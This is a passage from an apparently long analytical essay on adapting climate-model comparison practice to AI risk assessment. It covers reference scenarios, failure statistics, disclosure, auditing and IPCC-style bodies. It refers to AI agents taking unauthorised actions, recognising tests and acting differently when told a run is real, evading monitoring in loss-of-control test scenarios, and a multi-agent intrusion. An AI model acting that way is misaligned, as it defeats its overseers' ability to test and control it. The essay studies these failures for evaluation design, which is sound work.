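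Later systems may also learn from published accounts of the intrusion, just as one learned climate model in AIMIP was trained on part of its test period. A system that recognises the intrusion may avoid the known mistake and make a similar one elsewhere. The intrusion is therefore more useful for designing realistic test conditions than for supplying numbers. Anthropic has already used it this way, building one of its September tests around parts of the attack.

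### A sketch of a reference scenario

Stix and colleagues focus on what a system's operators control and set aside its abilities and propensities, which researchers still understand poorly. They examine the system's deployment context (its purpose and where it works), its affordances (the means it has to affect the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). An agent with an email account has the affordance to write to customers but may lack permission to do so without approval. These categories suit a reference scenario because its designers can fix all three in advance. The following scenario is invented.

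| Element | What the scenario fixes |
|---|---|
| Setting | An agent maintains software for a company with 200 employees |
| Access | The company's code, its test computers and a set of outside websites |
| Permissions | The agent may propose changes, but a person must approve anything that leaves the company |
| Task | Repair a fault within a day; in half the runs, no permitted repair exists |
| Information about the setting | A third of the runs describe it as practice, a third as real, and a third say nothing |
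| Oversight | An automatic monitor checks the agent's activity every hour, and one person can stop it |
| Point of failure | The agent's first unauthorised action that would affect somebody outside the company |

Assessors would report how often each system reaches the point of failure, how often it stops by itself, and how long the overseers take to notice. Comparing the two versions of the task would show how much an impossible goal contributes to failure. If a system fails in 2 per cent of the runs with a permitted solution and 12 per cent of those without, most of its failures come from pressure to finish. Telling the system whether a run is "practice" or "real" helps with the problem of systems recognising tests, since a large difference between the two results shows that the system's conduct depends on what it is told.

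All the runs would have to happen in a sealed copy of the company's network, whatever the agent is told. AISI now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the system behaves as expected. But a sealed environment is easier for the agent to recognise as artificial, so safer tests may be less realistic.

A system that never fails in the scenario could still fail often in use. If it has no failures in n independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 per cent, and a system that does a million such tasks a year could fail 30,000 times. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. AISI estimates that a run of its network range with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, and at that price three million runs would cost about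 $255 million. The scenario is therefore more useful for comparing systems that sometimes fail than for certifying that a system never will.

As with misuse, assessors would still have to estimate how often real companies deploy agents under similar conditions and how much damage a failure causes, because no test measures either.

### Failures that nobody has imagined

Fixed scenarios test only for what their designers thought of, which is a serious weakness. Classical risk assessment works in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can specify in advance how a component might fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers can't do this for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended environments.

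The incidents of 2026 show how a standard scenario could miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal the behaviour behind its own incidents, because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. That combination arose from mistakes in the set-up, and few designers would have written it into a standard scenario. A standard written for single agents would also have missed the cooperation among hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only when Anthropic's staff were already using it under monitoring.

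A common list could make matters worse if developers trained their systems to pass it and stopped looking for anything else. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Without such a test, a developer couldn't tell whether its system had improved generally or had only learned the published scenario.

Much of this objection applies to scenarios that prescribe how a failure unfolds. The scenario sketched above fixes the conditions and the point of failure, but not how the system reaches it. AISI had not planned for any system to attack a real software project, yet its testers could recognise the attack as out of bounds when they saw it. A fixed scenario can catch an unimagined route in the same way. It can't catch a failure that occurs only under conditions nobody included, such as a new kind of cooperation between agents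 from different companies.

Assessors need other methods alongside the common scenarios to find dangers that those scenarios miss. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that systematically examines a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of action and possible areas of impact, instead of starting from a list of familiar dangers. Monitoring in real use can reveal further cases, and each can become a new scenario while the old ones stay unchanged for comparison. CMIP divides its work similarly, between compulsory experiments and specialist projects. Some variants of each scenario would have to stay secret, though, because an AI system can learn from a published test.

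## Do the conditions that make climate comparisons work hold for AI?

Common scenarios are only part of why climate comparisons work. Climate modellers can also check their models against observations, publish their results in full, work mostly for public bodies, take years over each round and treat future emissions as a fixed input. Jackson and colleagues discussed the corresponding problems for AI at a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. None of the five conditions fully holds for AI, though some of the gaps weaken predictions of harm more than they weaken comparisons between systems.

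### Checking a risk model without outcomes

Climate models are based on the same physical laws, and modellers can compare a simulated past with the measured one. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Risk models for AI catastrophes have no such record, because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for catastrophes to test the models would defeat their purpose.

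But nobody can check a climate projection for 2100 either. Scientists trust the projections because they have tested parts of the models, for example by using satellites to measure how water vapour traps heat. Risk modellers can test parts of their models too, and the workshop participants suggested several ways to do so.

Modellers can test a risk model with sensitivity analysis, changing a single input across its plausible range to see how far the result moves. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. They can also check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. Both tests show only that the model is consistent with itself, so a model that leaves out the way the harm really happens could pass them.

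Trials with people can test a risk model's assumptions about a single step of an attack. Suppose a model assumes that novice hackers complete a step 20 per cent of the time without an AI system and 30 per cent with it. By the formula given earlier for comparing success rates, organisers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 1,000, they would need more than 23,000 people in each group. Trials can therefore test steps that people often complete, but not a whole attack path that almost nobody completes.

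The baseline is also getting harder to observe. As criminals start to use AI routinely, assessors will have fewer attacks made without it to measure, and incident records rarely show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect that assessors may eventually have to recruit people and give only some of them an AI system.

For loss of control, assessors can at least observe conduct in a test environment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) validates its framework on 20 scenarios, each combining a misaligned motive, an ability to do harm and a way to evade monitoring. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ in surface details, for a total of 400 cases. This variation makes it harder for a system to pass by recognising a familiar story, though the system may still recognise that it is being tested.

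*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is no history of failures. This avoids false precision but makes systems harder to compare. If each band covers a factor of ten and one system's risk is 50% higher than another's, the two will fall in the same band about four times out of five. Assessors who want to compare systems should therefore also publish the estimate behind each band, however rough.

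### Several risk models in place of one

The workshop participants largely agreed that AI needs several risk models rather than one standard model, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is accurate near the threshold and probably cautious. A company choosing between safeguards needs a model that shows how each safeguard reduces harm, and rough estimates may be enough.

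Another reason is that disagreement between models shows which assumptions matter, as it does in climate science. For example, most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. The average chance per step is 60 per cent, so a model with independent steps gives

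0.6⁵ = 8 per cent

But a system that is strong at one step is probably strong at the others. If it is strong or weak at all five, the chance of completing the attack is

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = 30 per cent

These links are hard to model because five inputs can be linked in 10 pairs and ten inputs in 45, and assessors have little evidence about most of the links. A simple model and a detailed one can both be reasonable, and a gap between their results shows how much the links matter.

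Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on what to do may matter more than agreement on the amount of harm. In this invented example, two risk models estimate how much harm three safeguards would prevent each year.

| Safeguard | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | $60 million | $900 million |
| Filtering harmful requests | $30 million | $300 million |
| Warning likely victims | $10 million | $150 million |

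The models differ at least tenfold, but they rank the safeguards in the same order. If the three safeguards cost the same and a company can afford only one, it should vet its users, whichever model is right.

If vetting costs $200 million a year, the order is no longer enough, because vetting is then worthwhile under model 2 but not under model 1. The order also doesn't show whether the remaining harm is acceptable, which is the question behind capability thresholds. And two risk models built on the same data can agree on the wrong order, just as climate models that share code can agree on a wrong result.

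Jackson and colleagues suggest combining risk models by Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to give more weight to models that predict well. AI risk assessors lack the outcomes needed to build a record of successful predictions, so they have little basis for the weights. Publishing each model's result would therefore be more informative than publishing a weighted average.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

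Anyone can download CMIP's results and examine the scenarios behind them. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi could challenge RCP8.5's coal projections because its developers had published them. Publishing an emissions scenario also doesn't give anyone a new way to cause harm.

Publishing a detailed AI threat scenario might help an attacker, because it lists the steps of an attack, gives estimates of which ones usually fail and shows where an AI system helps most. A developer's full assessment could also reveal trade secrets, such as how its safeguards work.

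The workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which developers would share the general findings of their risk models widely and give the detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

However, the numbers matter a great deal for comparison, especially the number of attackers and the damage. The two sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario differed most on these inputs, which are also among the least useful to a criminal. Developers could therefore publish their assumed attempts and damage and share the success rate of each step only with auditors.

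Assessments of biological weapons risk need more secrecy, because even an outline of the steps could help someone make a weapon. A government institute could receive two developers' assessments, check that both used the same scenario and publish only the ratio of the results. The public would have to trust the institute, and mistakes would probably last longer with fewer people checking. The coal assumption in RCP8.5 survived for years even though it was public.

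Developers may also keep quiet for legal reasons. If a company reports a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy, and the harm then happens, the report could be used as evidence against the company. Participants suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The protection would need limits, so that a company couldn't escape liability by reporting a danger and then doing nothing about it.

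They also wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to collect reports. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. NASA is a government agency but doesn't regulate airlines, so the example suggests that independence from the regulator matters more than independence from government.

### Who gains from a low estimate

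Most climate modelling centres are public bodies, and a centre earns nothing extra if its model projects less warming than the others. An AI developer, however, can release a system earlier and with fewer restrictions if the system looks safer.

A common scenario limits how much a developer can lower its harm estimate by choosing favourable assumptions. If a developer understates the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success by 20 per cent each, its estimate falls to 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the true value. If the scenario fixes attempts and damage, understating the success rate by 20 per cent lowers the estimate by only 20 per cent. But a developer could still test its system half-heartedly, and the scenario wouldn't reveal that.

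The best argument for still letting developers do the assessment is that they know their systems and have full access to them. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers often can't examine a system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some workshop participants thought developers should build at least the baseline risk model, and outside evaluators should challenge and extend it with their own information. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which regulators require developers to model risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They present it as one option, because nobody has settled who should do the modelling and auditing.

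An auditor that depends on developers for business also has a reason to report low risk. The participants said that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it, and Jackson and colleagues propose studying random assignment of auditors. Suppose five auditors would estimate the harm from a system at $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 million. A developer that can choose its auditor would get the $20 million estimate, while random assignment would give an average estimate of $60 million.

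Companies can take part in an honest comparison. NVIDIA and Google entered AIMIP, and Henn and colleagues published the errors of both companies' models alongside everyone else's. But a company doesn't face a delayed release or a fine if its learned climate model warms too slowly. Companies have a far stronger incentive to look good when the result decides whether they may sell their product.

### Years for climate, months for AI

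Scenarios can be out of date before researchers finish using them, as the long process behind CMIP6 showed. Even AIMIP, a small comparison, took about 18 months to get from the first proposal to the paper on its first phase, which came out in May 2026. If the tasks that AI systems can complete double in length every seven months, the current rate in the OECD's scenarios, they become about six times as long in 18 months. A comparison of AI risks on that schedule would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

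In climate science, much of the time a model comparison takes goes into preparing input data and simulating centuries, and an AI reference scenario needs neither. The scenario's attackers, targets and units of harm change more slowly than AI systems do, so it can stay fixed for a while, and assessors can rerun a test on a new system fairly quickly.

The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but most wanted changes in the evidence to trigger updates, and not the calendar alone. Possible triggers include:

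- the release of a much more capable AI system
- a new kind of attack campaign
- the results of a new capability test
- evidence that a central assumption no longer holds

The people who maintain a risk model need a list of its assumptions to notice when one has failed. For each assumption, the list should give the evidence and how confident they are in it. They can then check the list against incident databases, intelligence on attackers and records of how people use AI systems.

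The first trigger could be met several times a year. In 2026, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra each raised questions about cyber thresholds. To keep results comparable after a revision, assessors could run one older system through both versions of the scenario. Suppose the older system's estimated extra harm is $20 million under the old scenario and $30 million under the new one. If the revision affects both systems in the same proportion, a newer system estimated at $60 million under the new scenario would correspond to about $40 million under the old one.

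This work needs funding, and participants worried that risk modelling and AI testing are already short of resources and will struggle to keep up.

### Attackers and defenders who react

A climate model's results don't change the emissions fed into it. This is partly a simplification, since governments do cut emissions in response to projections, and scenario designers leave out the damage climate change does to economies. But these responses take years or decades, so using a fixed emissions path is reasonable.

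Reactions to a new AI system can start within weeks, as criminals change tactics, companies repair weaknesses and developers tighten their safeguards. Suppose criminals try to attack companies 1,200 times a year, spread evenly. Without the AI system, 10 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the baseline loss is $120 million a year. The new system raises the success rate to 20 per cent.

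| Reaction during the year | Total harm | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | $240 million | $120 million |
| Defenders restore the old success rate after three months | $150 million | $30 million |
| The same, but attackers double their attempts in those three months | $210 million | $90 million |

The AI system and its test results are the same in all three rows. Most current risk models correspond to the first row, because they describe one attack against a defender who doesn't change.

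Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could build reactions into a risk model, but that this adds many more uncertain inputs. Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects in a diagram with a probability for each link, need extensions to represent loops. Agent-based models, which simulate the decisions of individual attackers and defenders, can represent them directly. Modellers could instead keep risk models simple and replace them often.

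A reference scenario could avoid part of the difficulty by fixing the reaction too, for instance by assuming that defenders recover after three months. Two developers' estimates would then be comparable even if the real recovery took six months. Climate scenarios specify climate policy in advance in the same way. Fixing the reaction works less well when it depends on the AI system. For example, a developer may be able to withdraw one system within hours but be unable to recall another that people have downloaded.

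The AI system may be the hardest part to hold constant. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that it can discover new ways to fail, so a list of failure paths can become incomplete even if the scenario stays the same.

### Does AI need its own IPCC?

The workshop participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC, which combines the work of many independent groups into a common view. Bommasani (2025) also uses the IPCC as an example in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS is the leading annual AI research conference. Bommasani argues that AI has ways to produce and summarise evidence but no established way to reach scientific agreement on policy questions.

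The IPCC's procedures account for much of its authority. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. The authors argue until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they report their uncertainty in standard terms with fixed probabilities, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. AI developers, by contrast, don't define "significant" help in their thresholds. Governments edit the IPCC's summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

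Bommasani acknowledges that consensus reports may play down extreme possibilities, because authors agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus report could give the least coverage to the catastrophes that reference scenarios are meant to address. Publishing the results of several risk models side by side would keep the high estimates visible even if most experts doubted them.

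The workshop participants worried instead that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They thought its reports had understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. That would be weak evidence of political pressure, because the IPCC had scientific reasons to give less weight to the hottest models in 2021. But AI developers and the governments that support them would have strong commercial and strategic reasons to press for low estimates.

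Governments can also influence the IPCC without changing the wording of its reports. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The IPCC's chair suspended the session without an agreed timetable or budget. Scientists have a veto over the reports' wording, but they have none over the timetable, which all 195 member states must agree on.

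Both sides of the dispute over the IPCC's timetable have reasonable-sounding arguments. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter from ministers of 35 countries, who want the reports before a United Nations review of climate action in 2028 and blame "entrenched interests" for the delay. Saudi Arabia, China and India are among the countries that want more time. In *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says that a very fast process wouldn't be inclusive. Scientists from poorer countries may struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. But in bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), a long-time IPCC contributor accuses several governments of using the consensus rules to slow the process.

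Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that governments had narrowed the choice to four timetables by the end of the session. The last of the three main reports would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest. A ten-month difference is a nuisance in climate science, but it would be long enough for several generations of AI systems to appear.

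Bommasani proposes starting with small pilots at NeurIPS: a standing working group, a track for papers that try to build agreement, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Two of the suggested topics, which tests of AI systems researchers trust and how to set thresholds, bear directly on comparison. Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to measure it. For example, many experts accept that the risk of releasing systems openly should be judged by the extra risk it adds, though they disagree about how large that is.

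This is a promising route to a common method, but NeurIPS isn't independent of the companies whose risks it would discuss. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can handle this. Those rules work because a reviewer with an interest in one paper can step aside, but a threshold affects every large developer at once, and many of the people who understand the tests best work for one.

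The United Nations has since set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries and includes only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members serve three-year terms, independent of governments and companies, and plan a full report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel's central difficulty, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

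A panel that waits for broad agreement can't also assess each new AI system quickly. In climate science, CMIP organises the experiments and a separate body, the IPCC, assesses the results, so modelling centres could start running the new scenarios in spring 2026 while governments were still arguing about when the IPCC's reports should appear.
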